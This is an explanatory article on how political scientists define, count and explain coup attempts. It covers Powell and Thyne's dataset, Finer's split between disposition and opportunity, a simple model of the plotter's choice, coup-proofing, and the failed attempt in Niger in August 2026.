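# Willingness and ability in the study of coup attempts

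## What counts as a coup and how coups are studied

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's own elite to remove the person who governs it. It differs from a revolution or a civil war mainly because the people who carry it out are a small group that already holds posts inside the state, rather than a crowd or a rebel army. Most coups are bloodless, and about half of the attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Political scientists who study why coups happen distinguish an actor's disposition, or willingness to attempt one given its motives, grievances and expected gains, from its ability to organise an attempt and make it succeed. Some officers have strong grievances but cannot coordinate a coup, while others could seize the capital but do not want to.

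### The definition, clause by clause

Most statistical work on coups starts from a list of events in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, published in 2011. Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier datasets, found that their compilers disagreed about what a coup was, and wrote their own definition. They define a coup attempt as an effort "to unseat the sitting executive" that is "illegal and overt" and comes from "the military or other elites within the state apparatus".

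A coup has to target the chief executive. When Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne call it a mutiny. The Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, but this was not a coup either because Frondizi stayed in office.

The perpetrators have to belong to the state, though they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win over the military. Powell and Thyne argue that counting only attempts by soldiers would bias the list towards successes, since civilians in government often start an attempt before the army decides whether to allow it. Foreign powers may help but may not lead. The 1953 coup in Iran counts because Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq, although the CIA took part. Idi Amin's fall in 1979 is excluded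 because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

The act must also be illegal, which leaves out ordinary political pressure such as a Thai general's blunt public advice in 2008 that his prime minister resign. And it must be overt, meaning that somebody makes a visible move to take power. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify repression. As a result, the data exclude a real conspiracy that the police break up the night before. The definition requires neither violence nor a minimum number of deaths.

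An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The main alternative, from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, counts a coup as successful if the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but this requires knowing what they wanted. For example, the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 then barred soldiers from standing in the next elections, and a coder would have to guess whether they had planned to do so.

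Everyday usage is looser. In an allAfrica analysis (2026), John Mukum Mbaku describes a military coup as "the ouster of an elected president or head of state". Read literally, this definition excludes failed attempts, which are half of what researchers study.

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate records from the fourteen older datasets. After merging duplicates, they checked the remaining 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records and rejected about 810. The table gives the main reasons but omits events whose dates were too vague to match to anything.

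| Why Powell and Thyne rejected the event | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that it happened | 171 | |
| Plot or rumour without an overt move | 167 | Haiti, October 2000: the government arrests eight senior police officers |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 | El Salvador, 1981: the FMLN guerrillas' first major offensive |
| Self-coup by the sitting executive | 52 | Syria, 1962: Premier el-Azm reaches for extra-constitutional control |
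| Target was not the chief executive | 46 | South Vietnam, December 1964: officers dissolve the legislature and leave the president in place |
| Legal removal | 45 | Syria, 1962: el-Azm first takes office by a vote of confidence |
| Popular protest | 43 | South Korea, 1960: student riots against the Rhee government |
| Assassination from outside the state | 25 | Rwanda, 1994: the killing of President Habyarimana |
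| Foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 | Uganda, 1979: the Tanzanian invasion |

The line between protest and coup is still hard to draw. After rioters stormed government buildings in Brazil on 8 January 2023, many observers spoke of a coup attempt. Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, writing in The Loop, argued for distinguishing coup advocacy from a coup attempt.

### The count so far

The 2011 list has 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Africa had 169, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s.

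The near-even split between success and failure deserves some caution, because failed attempts are easier to miss. A change of ruler is hard to overlook, but an attempt that loyal troops crush in an hour, in a country with few foreign reporters, may never reach a newspaper. Powell and Thyne took 77 per cent of their listed sources from the *New York Times*. They looked for bias by checking whether the events they could not verify clustered in particular regions or years, and found no statistically significant pattern. This check covers only events that somebody recorded, so it cannot rule out small failures that nobody did. If there are many of these, the true success rate is below one half.

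Powell and Thyne have kept updating their list. By the end of 2023 it held 491 attempts and 245 successes, according to the working paper *coups and regimes*, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) put the total at more than 490 in July 2026. Several recent events should be added to the 2023 figure. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that within eight weeks in late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and others failed to do so in Benin. The Guinea-Bissau coup meets the seven-day test, since the junta was still in office a year later, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

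The latest case, Niger, shows that whether an event counts as a coup attempt can depend on the clause about the target. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta across the capital for several hours. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) treated the event as a mutiny by young soldiers. The defence minister's statement that a group of soldiers took hostages at a barracks and fired on "sensitive sites" fits that reading. But *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) also reports a security source's account that the soldiers tried to enter the presidential palace and that the presidential guard drove them back. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (Ben Hammou, 2026) calls the event an apparent attempt to seize power. Powell tentatively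 added it to the list as a coup attempt the same day.

Those four events bring the total to at least 495 attempts and 247 successes. The count includes nothing from 2024 or most of 2025, and it will change because Powell has announced "substantial revisions" to the whole series.

### How the datasets differ

Other teams have built lists with different rules. For their Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, include only attempts by officers of the regular armed forces and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days instead of seven. They count 477 attempts and 229 successes from 1950 to 2017, against 475 and 235 in the Powell and Thyne data, but they dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They wanted information on the plotters, so they sort attempts by whether the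 leader was a political insider. They class Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as an outsider's and his 1954 coup as an insider's, because by then he sat on the junta. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, have since classified the leaders of 474 coups, including civilians, by rank.

Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, built the Colpus dataset to record who the coup-makers were and what they wanted. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* uses closely related rules. At least one perpetrator must be a serving member of the military or security forces, and someone must take a concrete step, such as moving troops or announcing on the radio that the leader has gone. The appendix also separates coups that bring down a regime from "reshuffling" coups, which change the leader but keep the regime.

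The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois counts the widest range of events. Its current version lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. The compilers added 66 of these after reviewing events that Powell and Thyne had excluded, according to the Cline Center's version history. They also include self-coups, in which a ruler seizes extra power, so the Cline Center classes the assault on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as an attempted "auto-coup". Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude it. Researchers comparing totals across datasets need to remove the conspiracies and self-coups first.

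The fall of Jean-Bédel Bokassa, ruler of the Central African Republic, shows how such rules can change a country's coup record. On 20 September 1979 French paratroopers allied with David Dacko removed him from power. Powell and Thyne count this as a successful coup. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* excludes it as a foreign invasion and notes that the group's leader had already broken with the regime. Soldiers then overthrew Dacko on 1 September 1981, which both sources count as a coup. It comes two years after another successful coup in Powell and Thyne's list, but is the country's first in the appendix, which starts in 1970. Only Powell and Thyne's list would therefore give a researcher evidence from this case that coups lead to further coups. Excluding the 1979 event seems better, since it is hard to see how the paratroopers played more of a supporting role than the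 Tanzanian army did in Uganda.

### Country-years and base rates

To explain coups, researchers need to compare cases where an attempt took place with cases where none did, so they work with country-years. Each row of the data is one country in one year, such as Ghana in 1979, with columns for whether an attempt took place and for factors that might matter, such as income and regime type. Powell and Thyne's codebook describes a version of their list in this form, which uses 0 for no attempt, 1 for a failed attempt and 2 for a successful one, and can record up to four attempts in the same country and year.

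*Coups and regimes* divides the 491 coup attempts from 1950 to 2023 by the more than 12,000 country-years in that period, which gives a base rate of about 4 per cent. The share of country-years with at least one attempt is slightly lower, since some countries had several in one year. There were about 2 successful coups per hundred country-years.

If each year were an independent draw, a country with a 4 per cent yearly risk of a coup attempt would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one attempt in a decade. At that rate, someone who predicted "no attempt" for every country in every year would be right about 96 per cent of the time without learning anything about where or when attempts happen.

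### Reading a regression on a rare event

A regression estimates how the chance of an attempt varies with each predictor while holding the others fixed. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual tool is a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an attempt, the x's are the predictors and the b's are the coefficients. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. A positive coefficient means that higher values of the predictor go with more attempts. Its size is harder to interpret, because it measures a change in the logarithm of the odds. (Many coup studies use a probit model, which has a slightly different curve and needs the same care.)

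Comparing raw coefficients between a model of coup attempts and a model of whether attempts succeed is a mistake, because the same coefficient changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. A coefficient of 0.69, for example, doubles the odds. In the model of attempts, where the base rate is 4 per cent, the odds rise from 1:24 to 1:12 and the probability rises to 7.7 per cent, an increase of under 4 percentage points. In the model of success, where the starting point is about 50 per cent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 67 per cent, an increase of 17 points.

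For this reason careful studies report predicted probabilities, which the researcher computes by setting the predictors to chosen values. Even a large relative increase usually leaves an attempt unlikely. Military regimes account for 5.6 per cent of country-years in *coups and regimes* but over 22 per cent of the coups. That is about four times their share of country-years, or roughly 16 attempts per hundred country-years if the 4 per cent average holds for the same sample. The figure does not prove that military rule causes coups, because many such regimes came to power through a coup and the conditions that allowed it may remain.

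The rarity of attempts also limits the precision of any estimate. Most of the information in the twelve thousand country-years comes from the fewer than 500 with an attempt. If a condition holds in 240 country-years, about ten attempts would coincide with it by chance at the base rate, and thirteen or fourteen would not be unusual. A coefficient is called "statistically significant" when chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero, but researchers have proposed about a hundred predictors of coups, and when they test that many, some will pass by chance. To address this, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 of the proposed factors in three million combinations of models to see which held up regardless of which other factors were included.

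## The distinction between disposition and ability

An army has more weapons than any civilian body, is usually better organised, and is seen by many people as a symbol of the nation. Finer (1962), in *The Man on Horseback*, therefore thought the puzzle was why soldiers do not govern everywhere. He answered partly that soldiers are poor administrators of a complex economy and lack a recognised right to rule, and partly that an army needs both a disposition to intervene and an opportunity to do so. Most later work on coups keeps some version of this pair, though the meaning of the second term has changed.

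### Motives and mood

Finer sorted motives by whose interest the officers serve. In the broadest category, officers believe they are guardians of the national interest. Some think this gives them a right to rule, and others only a duty to step in when politicians fail. Finer found it hard to tell which officers were sincere because nearly every junta promises to leave. General Gürsel, who seized power in Turkey in May 1960, did hold elections the following year. But General Neguib, who said on the day of Egypt's 1952 coup that he would recall parliament, abolished the constitution within five months.

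Officers may also act for a class or a region. Egypt's Military Academy began admitting recruits from poorer families in 1936, and some of them, including Gamal Abdel Nasser, a postmaster's son, came to hate the class that governed them. But Finer rejected class as the general explanation, because Venezuela's army intervened for the same political party in 1945, against it in 1948 and for it again in 1958, and the country's ruling class can hardly have changed each time. His regional cases include interwar Yugoslavia, where 161 of the 165 serving generals in 1938 were Serbs and the army supported the monarchy's policy of centralising power at the Croats' expense.

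Finer counts corporate interest, meaning the army's concern for its own autonomy, budget and status, among the most widespread and powerful motives. In Guatemala in 1954, officers suspected President Arbenz of planning to arm a workers' militia. When rebels invaded, the officers refused to arm the militia and then demanded Arbenz's resignation. The last motive is personal interest. In 1931 Spain had 21,000 officers for some 200,000 men, and a captain with a family, poor pay and slow promotion had reason to hope that one of the country's 690 generals would rebel.

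These motives usually come mixed, and Finer did not think they were enough. He thought something had to turn them into an emotion, which he called mood, and he summed up disposition as "a skein of motives and mood". Officers already see themselves as a group apart from civilians, and a sense that nobody can stop them and a grievance can push them to act. The grievance is often humiliation. After the Turks drove the Greek army out of Smyrna in September 1922, officers who had escaped to Chios formed a revolutionary committee, forced the king to abdicate and had six of the ministers and generals they blamed for the defeat executed.

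Mood is the weaker half of this account because, as Finer admitted, direct evidence of it exists for only a handful of armies. For other armies, historians have to infer the mood from the coup itself, so they cannot use that mood to explain the coup.

### Opportunity, and what happens without it

Opportunity has three main sources in Finer's scheme. One is war or the threat of war, which makes civilians depend on their generals. In Germany during the First World War, Hindenburg and Ludendorff could get their way by threatening to resign. Another is a domestic crisis in which the government needs soldiers to keep order. The crisis may be open, with armed political movements so evenly matched that no government can rely on any of them, or latent, with a small ruling group holding down a population that hates it. Finer illustrates the latent kind with an American diplomat's telegram from Bolivia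 in 1937: "President Toro resigned last night after army withdrew its support." The third is a rise in the army's popularity while the government loses favour. Finer thought opportunities were greatest when civilians depended on the army and the army was also popular.

Finer expected that an angry army with no opportunity for a coup would usually hold back, because most people make "some kind of rational calculation" before acting on an emotion. He allowed that some armies act blindly. He treated motives as a necessary condition, so an opportunity without a motive should produce no coup.

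Two of his cases illustrate this. In 1923, facing left-wing risings, separatists in the Rhineland and disobedient troops in Bavaria, the German government gave emergency powers to the army under General von Seeckt. For nine months the army ran the country in support of the civilian government without replacing it. Seeckt had warned that abandoning the constitution would unleash a civil war. In Pakistan, General Ayub Khan said in 1958 that he had several times refused an offer from the late governor-general, Ghulam Mohammad, to take over the country. If this is true, he had the opportunity years before he had the disposition, although a general who has just taken power has good reason to describe himself as reluctant.

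The doctoral thesis *Military Intervention and Performance* objects that Finer's scheme is "a flow chart rather than a theory". The scheme has a third part, political culture, by which Finer meant how firmly the public is attached to civilian institutions. The thesis argues that blaming coups on weak attachment is a shallow explanation and cannot account for countries with similar cultures but very different numbers of coups. It adds that Finer never established what determines disposition, opportunity and culture or how they relate to one another. This last criticism seems the most damaging. Finer's scheme implies that an angry army with little opportunity and a contented army with a good opportunity are both less dangerous than an army with both anger and opportunity, but it gives no way to tell how much anger would make up for a given lack of opportunity.

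### From opportunity to ability

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) concentrated on the conditions that make a coup possible. Belkin and Schofer's *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003) lists his three preconditions: only a small fraction of the population takes part in politics, no foreign power can thwart the plot, and the institutions of the state are in one political centre. All three concern the target state rather than what the officers want. In 1983 Ekkart Zimmermann separated "push" factors, which motivate officers, from "pull" factors, which make a coup possible. Belkin and Schofer regard these as slightly different words for Finer's distinction.

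They also point out that a lack of "opportunity" covers two situations. Officers in the United States lack opportunities because civilian institutions are strong, while officers in Syria under the Assads lacked them because the ruler had worked hard to remove them. The second situation results from coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a coup less likely or less likely to succeed.

Peter Feaver's 1999 review of research on civil-military relations focused on the ruler's choices. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, adopts Feaver's classification, in which a ruler can try to reduce either "the disposition of the military to subvert" or its ability to do so. To reduce the disposition, a ruler can offer pay and perks. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia even offered his soldiers subsidised beer. To reduce the ability, a ruler can set up parallel chains of command or build up a secret police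 and a presidential guard as armed rivals to the army. Feaver was sceptical of legal restraints, which work only as long as soldiers are willing to obey the law. Some measures affect both disposition and ability. A purge, for example, removes officers whom the ruler suspects of disloyalty and also leaves the army less competent.

Powell preferred ability to opportunity because many coups succeed or fail before the public knows about them, so the forces near the palace usually matter sooner than public opinion does. But he describes Finer's "opportunity" as a matter of the army's popularity and whether a coup would look justified, which leaves out the government's dependence on the army, a subject Finer discussed at length. Opportunity and ability differ, since a war can give officers an opening without making them any better at organising a conspiracy. For a plotter deciding whether to act,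 however, both affect the chance of success, so it is convenient to count opportunity as part of ability.

### The plotter's choice as an inequality

Powell argues that plotters should hold back until the likely rewards and the chance of success outweigh the consequences of failure. Failed plotters face prison, exile or execution, and others may suffer with them. Kenya purged the officer corps of an entire service, and in Liberia reprisals extended to massacres of the ethnic groups associated with a coup. Nine coup attempts led to at least a thousand deaths, the usual threshold for a civil war. Amnesties are rare, and plotters usually get one only by seizing power first and then negotiating their exit.

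The same reasoning fits in one line. Let p be the plotter's chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the cost of failure and S the value of leaving things as they are. A plotter who cares only about expected value acts when

pV − (1 − p)C > S

The left side is the prize weighted by the chance of winning it, minus the cost weighted by the chance of paying it. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + C) > C + S, so the plotter acts when p is above the threshold

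p* = (C + S) / (V + C)

The values in the table are illustrative and do not come from any real coup.

| Situation | V | C | S | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The ruler makes officers more comfortable | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| The prize doubles | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The status quo is as good as the prize | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 |
| The officer expects dismissal | 10 | 20 | −8 | 0.40 |
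| The officer expects a failed plotter's fate anyway | 10 | 20 | −20 | 0.00 |

Disposition sets the threshold, through V, C and S, and ability determines p, the chance of success. Suppose a group of officers has a 0.75 chance of success, which meets their threshold, so they would act. The ruler can stop them by raising their pay, which lifts the threshold to 0.80, or by creating a presidential guard, which cuts their chance to 0.60. An observer sees no coup either way, which is one reason disposition and ability are hard to separate in data.

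The last three rows correspond to Finer's cases where one element is missing. If officers already have everything a coup could bring them, the threshold is 1 and they won't attempt one however able they are. An officer who expects to be shot whether or not he tries has nothing to lose, so he will act on almost any chance of success. Disposition alone can therefore produce an attempt, though it is unlikely to succeed. Idi Amin was between these extremes when he overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971. *coups and regimes* recounts that Obote was trying to remove him from his command.

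The inequality partly answers the flow-chart objection, because it specifies how much of one element makes up for a lack of the other. It also shows that Finer misclassified one part of what he calls "mood". The sense that nobody can stop the army is a belief about p, so it belongs under ability, or at least under what officers think their ability is.

That belief may often be wrong. If plotters judged their chances accurately and acted only above the threshold, their success rate would be at least as high as the average threshold. About half of recorded attempts succeed, so the average threshold must then be about one half or lower. With S at zero, the prize must be worth at least as much as the loss from failure, which can include execution. Either many plotters value power very highly, or they expect to suffer if they do nothing, or they overrate their chances, and we cannot tell which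 from the success rate.

Taylor (2003) raises a more basic difficulty in *Politics and the Russian Army*. The assumption that officers pursue their self-interest predicts very little, because after any event somebody can find values of V, C and S that fit. Taylor sees no way to get predictions from it without adding facts about the state and the army, such as whether the state is strong, whether the army is divided, whether the government respects the army's interests and whether officers think coups are illegitimate. He is right, and the inequality is best treated as a way of sorting such facts by the term they affect. For instance, division within the army lowers p, and respect for the army's interests raises S.

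The value of the prize, V, depends on what the plotters can do after they win. *Electoral Reversals*, a working paper on why some coups lead to elections, models plotters as deciding first whether to attempt a coup and then, if it succeeds, whether to hold elections. V is then the value of whichever option the winners prefer. Once a coup has begun, the status quo is no longer an option. Taylor cites the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that neutrality is then an officer's worst choice, because the winning side will punish it. The inequality therefore describes the people who start a coup better than those who must decide whether to join one.

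### Leaders who attacked term limits

Powell compares several leaders to show that motives alone do not explain coups. Soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits, and President Mamadou Tandja of Niger in 2010 after he abolished them. Four other leaders stayed in office after similar changes, and by Powell's account none of them became the target of a coup over it. Ecuador's legislature loosened the one-term limit for President Rafael Correa a year to the week before Zelaya fell, and Nicaragua abolished its term limits less than six months after Zelaya's fall. Chad and Algeria, both neighbours of Niger, had dropped theirs before Tandja fell.

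He concludes that the motives may have been similar but that the plotters differed in their ability to organise and carry out a coup. In terms of the inequality, the threshold was about the same in all six countries, and only Honduras and Niger had a p above it.

The comparison shows that an attack on term limits is not enough to bring about a coup, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that ability made the difference, because the six cases share a provocation but may differ in disposition. *Coups and regimes* describes how Tandja dissolved the court that opposed him and called a referendum to extend his rule. In Ecuador, the legislature made the change. Officers in Niger could more easily see themselves as defending the constitution, which is Finer's national motive. Officers elsewhere may also have been better paid or may have liked their president, and either would raise S and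 with it the threshold.

Powell's comparison does not include how officers in the six countries felt or how strong the rival forces around each president were. Even with that information, six cases chosen with their outcomes known could not settle the matter. Powell then tested the effect of coup-proofing statistically across many countries. The comparison itself would favour ability only if there were evidence that officers in Algeria or Chad objected as strongly as those in Niger and held back because they expected to lose.

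## Grievances inside the armed forces

How officers feel about their ruler depends partly on how the army treats them. Most grievances inside an army lower S, the value of leaving things as they are in the plotter's inequality. An officer whose pay no longer supports his family, or who has watched a less able rival win promotion, gives up less by risking his career. When politicians start choosing regimental commanders, officers lose autonomy and have less reason to count on their next promotion. A purge threatens an officer's whole career. Heavy losses at the front can make obedience about as dangerous as rebellion, which lowers the threshold for acting close to zero.

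### Counting the grievances

William Thompson's *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973) was an early attempt to sort these motives across many countries. It covers 1946 to 1970 and, according to Powell and Thyne, counts only cases where the regular armed forces used or threatened force against the chief executive. Thompson separated corporate grievances (over the army's standing, autonomy, pay and budget) from those of individuals and factions within the army and from complaints about society at large.

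*Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* (1980) used 229 military coups from the same years to test whether corporate motives are more common in coups against civilian governments, as they should be if civilians neglect the army and military rulers look after it. Worldwide there was no statistically significant difference, and only the Asian coups gave the hypothesis real support. So having a general as president does not seem to settle the army's complaints. But the test covers only coups that took place, so it cannot show whether officers with a given grievance are more likely to act than officers without it.

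Samuel Huntington doubted that such grievances explain much. "Military explanations do not explain military interventions," he wrote in 1968, and he looked for causes in the surrounding society instead. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, quote this line and respond that later research on the structure of armed forces has undermined it. They write that civilian unrest can draw the army into a coup, or a coup can start inside the military, for example over spending cuts, with the plotters seeking popular support afterwards. Huntington still has a point, because soldiers almost everywhere would like better pay but very few attempt coups, so this grievance alone explains little of the variation in coup attempts.

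### Resources buy contentment and strength

In 1991 Huntington advised new democracies to keep their armies happy. His advice included giving soldiers "toys", meaning modern tanks, aircraft and electronics. But soldiers can also use tanks in a coup. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reports a consensus that extra resources make an army less willing to challenge its ruler but better able to do so.

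Buying equipment to please officers can provoke a coup attempt, as figures like those in the previous section show. Officers with a threshold of 0.67 and a 0.60 chance of success would hold back. New equipment might raise their threshold to 0.80, but if it also raised their chance of success to 0.85, they would act. Spending the same money on salaries would raise the threshold and leave the chance at about 0.60. Higher pay therefore looks safer than new equipment, though most statistics on military spending combine the two.

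Generous military spending is also hard to reverse. A ruler who cuts a large army's budget makes its officers discontented at once but leaves them armed. Sudduth cites work by Acemoglu and colleagues in which soldiers who expect such a cut overthrow the government before it happens. Svolik adds that officers may wrongly suspect a ruler of breaking a promise, because they cannot see everything the government does. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) find both accounts incomplete in *The Guardianship Dilemma*. A new democracy that cannot disband its army overnight still has good reason to keep paying it, and the government would have difficulty hiding the military budget from its officers.

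Studies have found different relationships between military spending and coups. Gabriel Leon's *Loyalty for Sale?* (2014) found that coups are more likely when military spending is low as a share of the economy, and that spending rises more after successful coups than after failed ones. Leon concluded that soldiers may stage coups partly to raise their funding. Sudduth, however, cites studies by Wang and by Powell that measured spending per soldier and found that better-funded militaries carry out more successful coups. Both findings can be true if poor funding makes soldiers more willing to attempt a coup, while good funding makes them more able to succeed. Counts of successful coups cannot separate these two effects, because a coup must be both attempted and won to be counted.

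### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs armed forces to deal with enemies, but forces strong enough to protect the government are also strong enough to replace it. Researchers call this old problem the guardianship dilemma. On this view, a ruler is most exposed to a coup when a serious threat forces her to build up the army.

McMahon and Slantchev think the logic is incomplete because whoever seizes power must also face the enemy. In their model, a ruler picks a general and gives him resources, and the general decides whether to stage a coup. Whoever is in charge afterward then faces a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. The general's strength is his competence multiplied by his resources. His chance of winning any fight is his strength divided by the sum of his strength and his opponent's.

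Let p be his chance of defeating the ruler's own defences and q his chance of defeating the outside threat. Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving under the ruler is worth b, and death or prison is worth 0. A coup costs him c, win or lose. Loyalty then pays bq and a coup pays pq − c, so he rebels when

q(p − b) > c

A bigger threat lowers q, which lowers the left side, because the prize is worth less if the winner will probably lose it to somebody else. The table uses illustrative values of 1 for the ruler's defences, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for c, and the payoffs are rounded.

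| General's strength | Outside threat | Chance of beating the threat (q) | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.36 | Loyal |
| 3 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.13 | Loyal |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.61 | Coup |
| 9 | 27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | Loyal |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always find a combination of military strength and benefits that keeps the army loyal, though McMahon and Slantchev concede that the army may then fight badly. The general may rebel when he knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If she arms him for a threat of 27 and he learns that it is only 1, he rebels. If she limits his strength to 3, he stays loyal whatever the threat, but has only a one-in-ten chance of defeating the larger one. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself,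 causes disloyalty.

They also dispute the common claim that dictators prefer loyal but incompetent officers to able ones. In the model, only the product of competence and resources matters, and competence costs the ruler nothing, so she does better to hire a capable general and give him fewer resources. They cite the careers of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq War as evidence. Sudduth, however, argues in a review that Saddam promoted mainly on political loyalty and sometimes punished competent officers to keep them from growing strong. The model may also leave out an able officer's capacity to win over colleagues, which a ruler cannot take away by cutting his budget.

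A further limit, more important for grievances, is that the loyal general receives the same b no matter how bloody the war is, as long as he wins. This assumption may be reasonable for a general at headquarters, but a lieutenant at a remote outpost can die in a war that his side wins.

### Purges and ethnic exclusion

A ruler can also remove the officers he distrusts. This makes any conspiracy they might have joined less likely to succeed, but it gives them a reason to conspire once they hear of the plan. Suppose some officers have a 0.50 chance of success and would attempt a coup only if that chance were at least 0.67. Once they expect dismissal, the threshold drops to 0.40 (see the table in the previous section), and they should act before the ruler does. A purge is therefore most dangerous to the ruler after rumours of it begin and before the arrests are complete. Idi Amin's coup against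 Obote fits this pattern.

Rulers often exclude some ethnic groups from the officer corps and recruit from communities that benefit from the regime, as Saddam Hussein did with Sunni Arabs, because these officers have the least to gain from overthrowing it. *The Ethnic Army and the State* (Harkness, 2016) argues that African leaders provoked coups by building armies around their own ethnic group or dismantling a predecessor's ethnic army, as the officers who stood to lose rebelled.

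According to Sudduth, Philip Roessler's 2011 study of sub-Saharan Africa found, by contrast, that purging rival elites and their ethnic groups from the regime lowers the probability of a coup attempt. But Roessler argued that it also raises the risk of civil war, since people shut out of the government can still rebel. Harkness and Roessler may be describing different stages of exclusion, which could provoke officers while it is under way and protect the ruler once they have gone.

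It is uncertain how much of the drop in coups the purges cause, because rulers choose when to purge. Biddle and Zirkle found that Saddam, who feared a coup, purged and rotated his officers, while North Vietnam's leaders, who did not fear one, relaxed their control. If that pattern is general, purges will be more common where the risk of a coup is high, and will look less effective than they are. But Sudduth's later research (2017) suggests that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond, for instance soon after a coup brings them to power. Purges would then look more effective than they are. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without a measure of how dangerous the rivals were before the purge.

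Measures that keep an army weak can also create new grievances. Sudduth describes a study by Pilster and Böhmelt of military engagements between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker had coup-proofed its forces relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed. Soldiers who survive such battles have good reason to blame the ruler for the losses.

### Niger, 29 August 2026

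General Abdourahamane Tiani took power in Niger in July 2023, saying that the elected president had failed to contain jihadist insurgents. Security then got worse. Ben Hammou, writing for The Conversation Africa, puts civilian and military casualties at nearly 2,000 in 2025. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers seized Air Base 101 at the capital's airport and attacked the presidential palace and state television.

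Most accounts agree that the attackers were young and came from the front. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) cites a Reuters report that troops from Ouallam, Tera and Dosso took part. DW's *Les purges et la répression de l'après-mutinerie* (2026) identifies the leading unit as a special reconnaissance battalion of the special forces (BSR-COS), which operates in Tillabéry, the deadliest front in the central Sahel in 2025. An opponent of the regime told DW that the alleged leader was a Major Maïhati, arrested at Tera. Yvan Guichaoua, a conflict researcher, said in RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) that nobody could yet reconstruct the chain of command or rule out the involvement of senior officers.

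The soldiers' likely grievances were low pay, dangerous deployments and the better treatment of the presidential guard. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Exposes Cracks in the Military* (2026), the vast majority of soldiers earn less than €150 a month, and many support six or more relatives on it. One soldier described going out in three vehicles against twenty to a hundred motorcycles. ABC News reported that an attack in the Dosso region killed at least 18 soldiers about a week before the attempt. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), the presidential guard, which Tiani had commanded for twelve years, received the best equipment and the safest postings.

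The mutineers made no public statement, according to AFP's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026), so these accounts of their motives come from analysts and diplomats. Guichaoua called frontline resentment "one of the theories". It is a good theory because the resentment was visible before the attack. In 2025 soldiers at Termit mutinied over living conditions and supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Still, many other soldiers with the same pay and the same enemy stayed out of the fighting in August.

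The case fits the old guardianship dilemma better than McMahon and Slantchev's reply to it. The junta had created and trained BSR-COS after 2023 to fight the insurgents, and after the attempt state television displayed what it called the battalion's arsenal of war. In the model, the prospect of inheriting such a severe insurgency should have kept the mutineers loyal, but the model's general is comfortable, unlike these soldiers. In the last row of the table, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.05 is enough to make the loyal general rebel.

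The presidential guard held the palace, as one would expect of a unit close to the ruler, but could not retake the air base alone. ABC News' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026) reports that the guard struggled until Russia's Africa Corps, which has 200 to 300 personnel in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. Three guardsmen died, and loyalist forces killed or arrested dozens of mutineers. Pape Ibrahima Kane, a governance expert, told DW that without the Russians, Niger would have a new government. That may overstate their role, since the guard had already repelled the assault on the palace.

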